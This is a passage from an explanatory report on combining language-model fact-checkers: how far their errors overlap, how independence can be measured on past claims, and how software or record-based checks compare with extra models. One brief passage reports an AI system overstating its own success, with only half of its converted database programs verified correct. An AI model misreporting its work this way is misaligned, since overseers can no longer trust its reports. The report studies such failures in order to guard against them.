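| Pythia | Seed | 0.0270 |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | Training data and procedure | 0.0289 |

The third row combines the nine groups that differ only in seed with four groups that mix five training recipes. The combined value was about the same as for the nine groups alone, whereas it would have been roughly a quarter higher if the four added groups had disagreed twice as much as the others. Changing the recipe therefore does not appear to make predictions differ much more than changing the seed does.

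The two generations of Qwen, whose training differs by more than the random seed, disagree 7% more than the Pythia seeds and 40% more than the DataDecide seeds trained on Dolma. But disagreement also varies by up to 30% between the families whose models differ only in seed, so Qwen's greater disagreement may have little to do with its training data.

These figures average over all the words in ordinary web pages. Two models could predict most sentences equally well and still differ on the few false claims that appear in only one of their training collections. Researchers could test this without training new models, because the DataDecide models are public. They could check whether two models trained on C4 accept the same false claims more often than a C4 model and a Dolma model do. But the largest has only 1.3 billion parameters, so many of its errors would be poor guesses rather than false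 claims learned from its training data.

### How much accuracy is independence worth?

A checker trained on unusual text, or rewarded for disagreement, will often be less accurate than the best model available. Suppose a newsroom's current checker accepts 10% of false claims. If a second checker accepts 30% and its errors are unrelated to the first's, both will accept 3% of false claims. If the second checker instead accepts 5% and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's, both will accept about 2.5%. The more accurate checker is therefore the better choice here, even though its errors are correlated with the first checker's.

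The accurate partner loses its advantage once the correlation passes 0.38. That could easily happen. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share more errors, and Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers.

False alarms also create work for the person reviewing the claims. The next table assumes 10,000 claims, half of them false, and a person who reviews every disagreement. It also assumes that each checker is wrong equally often about true and false claims, and that the checkers' errors are equally correlated for both.

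| Second checker | False claims that both accept | Claims a person must review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, ρ = 0.3 | 123 | 1,008 |
| 5% errors, ρ = 0.42 | 162 | 851 |
| 30% errors, ρ = 0 | 150 | 3,400 |
| 15% errors, ρ = 0 | 75 | 2,200 |

The independent checker with a 30% error rate exposes 12 more false claims than the accurate partner at a correlation of 0.42, but it requires about 2,550 more reviews, or roughly 200 for each extra falsehood caught. If only 5% of the claims were false, that ratio would rise to about 2,000. Few newsrooms could handle this many extra reviews, though a drug regulator might consider doing them for its most important claims.

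An independent checker with a 15% error rate would be much more useful. It and the current checker would both accept only 75 of the same false claims, compared with 123 or 162 for the accurate partner, although people would still have to review more than twice as many claims. Divergent training is worth pursuing if it makes errors nearly independent with only a moderate loss of accuracy. No published method has yet done this for factual claims.

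### Who would build a less accurate model?

Training a second model from scratch costs about as much as training the first. Most of the possible savings come from sharing text or training history, which can also make the models share mistakes. A developer with a fixed budget usually does better with one larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most of their ensembles predicted text worse than a single model with the same total budget. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, they estimated that a pair would overtake a single model only once each member had somewhere between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters. The small ensembles in *Pre-training under infinite compute* did better because the researchers reused a very limited amount of text many times, and a larger model had little more to learn from it.

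A developer can reduce the computation an ensemble needs by distilling it into one small model. In that study, a single model of 300 million parameters kept 83% of the improvement from an ensemble of eight models. Distillation makes a better predictor, but it loses the disagreements among the eight, which a newsroom could have used to find errors.

Developers also have little commercial reason to accept lower accuracy. Customers and leaderboards mostly evaluate each model on its own, so a model that gave up five percentage points of accuracy to make different mistakes would look worse than its competitors. The benefit would go to institutions that use it alongside another company's model. The developer would also need many examples of that other model's errors, and leading companies' terms of service commonly forbid customers from using a model's outputs to build a competitor. Even with permission,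 the developer would have to repeat some of the work whenever the other company released a new version, because a checker trained to avoid the mistakes of one Claude model may share those of the next.

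## How could a rule test for independence instead of counting developers?

A rule could limit how often an institution's checkers accept the same false claim, and let the institution use any models that stay under the limit. Such a rule could favor different models from a rule that counts developers. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same evidence on 300 claims. They scored how closely two models' errors matched, where 0 meant the overlap expected from accuracy alone and 1 meant errors on exactly the same claims. Alibaba's Qwen 27B scored 0.78 with Google's Gemma 31B and 0.52 with a smaller Qwen model. An institution already using Qwen 27B would have had 124 shared errors if it added Gemma and 88 if it added the smaller Qwen model.

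The two larger models erred mostly by being too cautious, often answering that the evidence was insufficient when the human annotators had found it sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed the prompt with the smallest model, so a different prompt might have changed the result. But an institution would have learned about the overlap only by testing the models.

### A procedure for testing checkers

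An institution could test its checkers in six steps.

1. Collect past claims from its own work whose truth people have established from records, measurements or expert investigation.
2. Run every candidate model on these claims at least twice, with the prompts and search tools that it will use in practice.
3. Count the false claims that each model accepts and the true claims that it rejects. For each pair, and for any larger panel, count the false claims that all members accept.
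4. Choose the members that let the fewest false claims through without rejecting too many true ones.
5. Decide what to do when the members agree and when they disagree.
6. Repeat the test whenever a model, prompt or search tool changes.

The claims should come from the institution's own work because results from one setting may not hold in another. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, describe a change whose effect on the sorting of users' requests depended on the installation. One installation gained 4.6 percentage points, another lost 3.4, and the last showed no difference. Grynets and colleagues therefore record the data version and settings with every result and do not compare results obtained under different conditions.

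The second run shows how much a model's verdicts vary by chance. In one test by Grynets and colleagues, a judge model changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with its randomness setting at zero. This variation can make two copies of one model look partly independent. An institution should therefore check that two models disagree more often than two runs of the same model do.

### What 200 past claims can show

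Suppose a fact-checking desk has 200 past claims, 100 true and 100 false. Its current checker accepts 10 of the false ones. The desk is considering B or C as a second checker, each of which accepts 12 of the false claims.

| | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted by both the candidate and the current checker | 4 | 7 |
| Estimated false agreement | 4% | 7% |
| 95% interval for false agreement | 1.6–9.8% | 3.4–13.7% |
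| Coverage (share of the current checker's errors exposed) | 60% | 30% |
| 95% interval for coverage | 31–83% | 11–60% |

B looks twice as useful as C, but the evidence is weak. Suppose only B catches four of the current checker's ten errors, and only C catches one. If the two candidates were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 37.5% of the time.

The intervals in the table use Wilson's method. The usual textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works poorly for small samples. If the desk found no joint failures, that formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as though the pair could never fail together, while Wilson's would give 0% to 3.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

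A rule must also specify whether the estimate or the top of the interval has to meet the limit. If the limit is 5% and only the estimate counts, B passes, although its true rate could be almost 10%. If the top of the interval counts, a pair tested on 100 false claims can pass only if it has no joint failures. A pair with a measured rate of 4% would need a sample of about 1,800 false claims to pass.

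Much lower limits are impractical. To show that a pair jointly accepts fewer than one false claim in 100,000, an institution would need to test the pair on about 384,000 false claims and find no joint failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* likewise notes that estimating very rare failures precisely takes too many runs to be practical.

The desk can save effort by focusing on false claims that its current checker has accepted, since only these affect coverage. With 100 such errors, it could estimate a coverage of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. Past corrections would supply some of these errors, but only those that somebody noticed.

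### What agreement and disagreement should trigger

The desk could adopt these rules before it starts using the pair.

| Verdicts | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Both accept a routine claim | The desk treats it as true, and a person rechecks a random 1 in 20 |
| Both accept a claim that could cause serious harm if false | A person consults the original record |
| The checkers disagree | A person investigates |
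| Both reject | The desk holds the claim until a person has looked at it |

The random rechecks also enlarge the test sample. If both checkers accept 400 routine claims a month, people recheck 240 of them a year. If 4% of those are false, the desk finds about ten new joint failures a year, more than twice as many as B and the current checker had in the original sample.

### Choosing members whose errors overlap

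With a dozen candidates, the desk could choose from 792 different panels of five. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, propose building the panel one model at a time. Their method starts with the model whose verdicts give the most information about the truth, which is usually the most accurate one. It then keeps adding the model that contributes the most new information,

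gain = I(Y; Xⱼ | X_S),

where Y is the truth, Xⱼ is the candidate's verdict and X_S stands for the verdicts of the models already chosen. The unit is the bit. If half of the claims are true, finding out for certain whether a claim is true is worth 1 bit.

For example, a first model that is right on 90% of both true and false claims supplies 0.53 bits. The table shows how much various second models would add.

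| Second model | Information added |
|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 0 bits |
| 90% accurate, error correlation 0.6 | 0.06 bits |
| 80% accurate, unrelated errors | 0.10 bits |
| 90% accurate, unrelated errors | 0.21 bits |

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if all the models' errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. The method can improve on choosing models by accuracy alone only when errors are correlated.

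In a test on 12 models with 8,366 true-or-false questions made from medical exams, the method's five-model panels were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so adding four more models brought little improvement. A method that penalised any similarity between verdicts did worse, at about 17.3%, because it chose models that were right only two thirds of the time.

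In one run, the first two models the method chose were both from OpenAI. A rule requiring the second checker to come from another developer would have excluded that pair. The next three were from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, so the method also chose other developers' models when they added something.

The method uses only the models' verdicts, but it needs many labelled claims. Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 questions to estimate how the verdicts related to the truth, and tested the panels on the rest. Five models can produce 32 combinations of verdicts, so 200 claims would give an average of about six examples of each, and some combinations would never appear. A small desk would do better to compare a few pairs of models directly.

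### Weighting votes by dependence

An institution that already has a panel could instead give less weight to members whose errors overlap. Kuai and colleagues used their two indices of shared failure to set each checker's weight:

weight ∝ q^κ × exp(−η₁R − η₂T).

Here q is the checker's accuracy, R is its average dependence on the other checkers, and T is its dependence on the model whose work it checks. The other symbols control how much each factor matters. Suppose two checkers have the same accuracy and the same R, and η₂ is 2. If T is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other, the first gets 69% of the weight and the second gets 31%.

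Kuai and colleagues tested the method on a panel of their three judge models.

| How the votes count | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equally | 84.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 88.1% |
| Weighted by accuracy and dependence | 88.2% |

The full method gained 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote, but weighting by accuracy alone gained 3.4, so there is little evidence that adjusting for dependence helps. The full method also needed 1,000 labelled questions to measure dependence and another 500 to set the weights, though it needed no access to the models beyond their answers. A desk with few labelled claims should therefore measure accuracy first.

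### When checkers read the same search results

Two independent models can still fail together if they read the same misleading pages. Suppose search results are misleading for 20% of false claims, and any model that reads the misleading results accepts the claim. Each model also accepts 5% of the remaining false claims, and the two models' errors on these are unrelated.

| | Same search results | Separate searches with unrelated mistakes |
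|---|---|---|
| False claims that each checker accepts | 24% | 24% |
| False claims that both accept | 20.2% | 5.8% |
| Coverage | 16% | 76% |

In practice, separate searches would help less than this, because search engines often find the same pages.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated errors of search from errors of judgement. One Qwen model checked 293 claims twice, first searching small collections of evidence that annotators had selected, then searching all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages.

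| Claims | Accuracy with selected evidence | Accuracy with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (based on Wikipedia) | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 (based on Wikipedia) | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC (from fact-checking organisations) | 65% | 36% |

For AVeriTeC, much of the relevant evidence never reached the model. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the claims, but the archive contained every cited page for only 39 of them, and the search returned material from all the cited pages for only six. Replacing the model would not have supplied the missing pages. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the model had to read raw web pages instead of the annotators' short answers.

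The Wikipedia results suggest that the problem was the model's judgement instead. Almost all the new errors were on claims the evidence could not settle, where the model found related passages and gave a definite verdict anyway. A model with better judgement might avoid these errors. On the other claims, the model did about as well as before. More searching did not clearly help on any of the datasets, even when the model planned the searches itself.

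The researchers also gave ten models from eight families identical evidence for the same claims. Annotators had marked 215 of the claims as clearly supported or refuted. On 26 of those 215, at least seven of the ten models had a final verdict of "not enough information". The evidence may have been insufficient, or the models may have shared too strict a standard of proof.

A rule should therefore test the whole system, including its search tools and sources. If two checkers share a search service, the institution should treat that service as a common cause of error even if the models come from different developers.

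### Checks that do not rest on a model's judgement

Some claims can be checked without asking a model whether they are true.

| Check | What settles the question | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | How the program behaves | The tests may miss the case that fails |
| Formal proof | A program that verifies each step | The formal statement may not match the original claim |
| Original record | A register, transcript or dataset | The record may be wrong or about something else |
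| Measurement | An instrument or a repeated experiment | The instrument or method may be faulty |
| Trained person | The person's own investigation | The person may rely on the same web pages as the models |

Running code can show that a system's own report of success is too optimistic. Grynets and colleagues checked 216 pieces of database software that an AI system had converted from one format to another. When they tested the pieces against a real database, they could show that only 108 were correct.

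A proof checker very reliably determines whether a proof follows from its assumptions, but a model may have written the statement to be proved. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system with this weakness. If a model translates "every patient improved" as "some patient improved", the checker can approve a valid proof of the wrong claim. A check that uses a search engine can still depend on a model too. *Grading the Graders* notes that the fact-checking tool FacTool gathers evidence with searches but leaves the final verdict to a language model.

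The evidence that such checks beat extra models is promising but limited. In the pilot study *VReAct* (2026), simple software checks on an AI agent produced eight of the nine corrections without extra model calls. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* compared six ways to make AI output more reliable. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not recover lost accuracy, and fixed software checks did better than paid models.

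Adding models may achieve little because they often make the same mistakes. In the legal knowledge test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The study concludes that better models or answers grounded in sources would improve reliability, while consensus would not.

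An institution can combine both kinds of check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses a model as a judge but never lets its approval overrule a failed software check. It keeps the model because some problems have no mechanical test. For example, fixed software cannot reliably tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Letting software make the final decision can also remove correct verdicts. In the search study, Pavlíček and colleagues used validation rules that replaced 24 verdicts with "not enough information". Ten of the original verdicts were right, and only five replacements corrected an error. One claim was that 35% of revenue goes to states. The software misclassified "states" as a reporting verb and sent the claim to a second review, which withheld the correct verdict.

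A software check can also succeed at its narrow task and still support a bad conclusion. In their other study, Pavlíček and colleagues had models check the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, using only passages about other claims. One passage mentioned a prank website called React 365. The models quoted it as evidence against the claim. The software confirmed that the quotation was genuine but could not detect that the passage was about something else. An institution should therefore test its software checks on labelled claims too.

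### Requiring developers to disclose training history

A rule could require the training records proposed earlier, especially the list of other models that helped produce the training data. Developers could give trade secrets to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish only which models are related. If a developer refused to provide its records, institutions could still test its model but would have to assume it shares a history with the other checker.

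Disclosure is useful because a small test can easily miss a rare falsehood that both models learned. Suppose the falsehood affects one false claim in 500. A sample of 100 false claims would then have an 82% chance of containing no example of it. If the developers' records show that one model learned medicine from the other, a medical journal knows to test more medical claims or choose a different partner.

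A pair of models would not pass on a clean record alone, because separately trained models can still fail together. Developers could also make false declarations, so regulators could spot-check them with the methods for detecting a hidden teacher.

### Objections to a testing rule

Running the test costs little, since ten models checking 200 claims twice produce only 4,000 verdicts. Establishing which claims are true is harder, and a small newsroom could never check 1,800 false claims on its own. Twenty newsrooms with 100 false claims each could share a collection of 2,000. They would still need separate results for subjects such as medicine, where the models' errors might overlap more.

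Developers might also train models to look different on the test, and a model can do this without becoming a useful second check. Suppose the first checker accepts 10% of false claims, and a copy of it reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. The error correlation falls from 1 to 0.62, but both models still accept the same 9% of false claims. The copy also makes more errors than the original. A rule should therefore limit false agreement and false alarms rather than correlation. Institutions can make it harder to tune models to the test by using new, unpublished claims and by buying access to the models without announcing a test.

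A limit on correlation could also force an institution to drop its best model, because more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, as Kim and colleagues found. A limit on false agreement avoids this problem, because a very accurate model accepts few false claims, whichever model it is paired with. The institution can keep its best checker and look for the partner that catches the largest share of its remaining errors, as Turkmen and colleagues' method does.

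A rule that counts developers may leave no suitable model to do the checking, especially in languages with few capable models. A rule that tests for independence leaves more options because two models from one company can pass. If no pair passes, the rule should require a person to consult the original record, or require another check that does not rely on a model's judgement.
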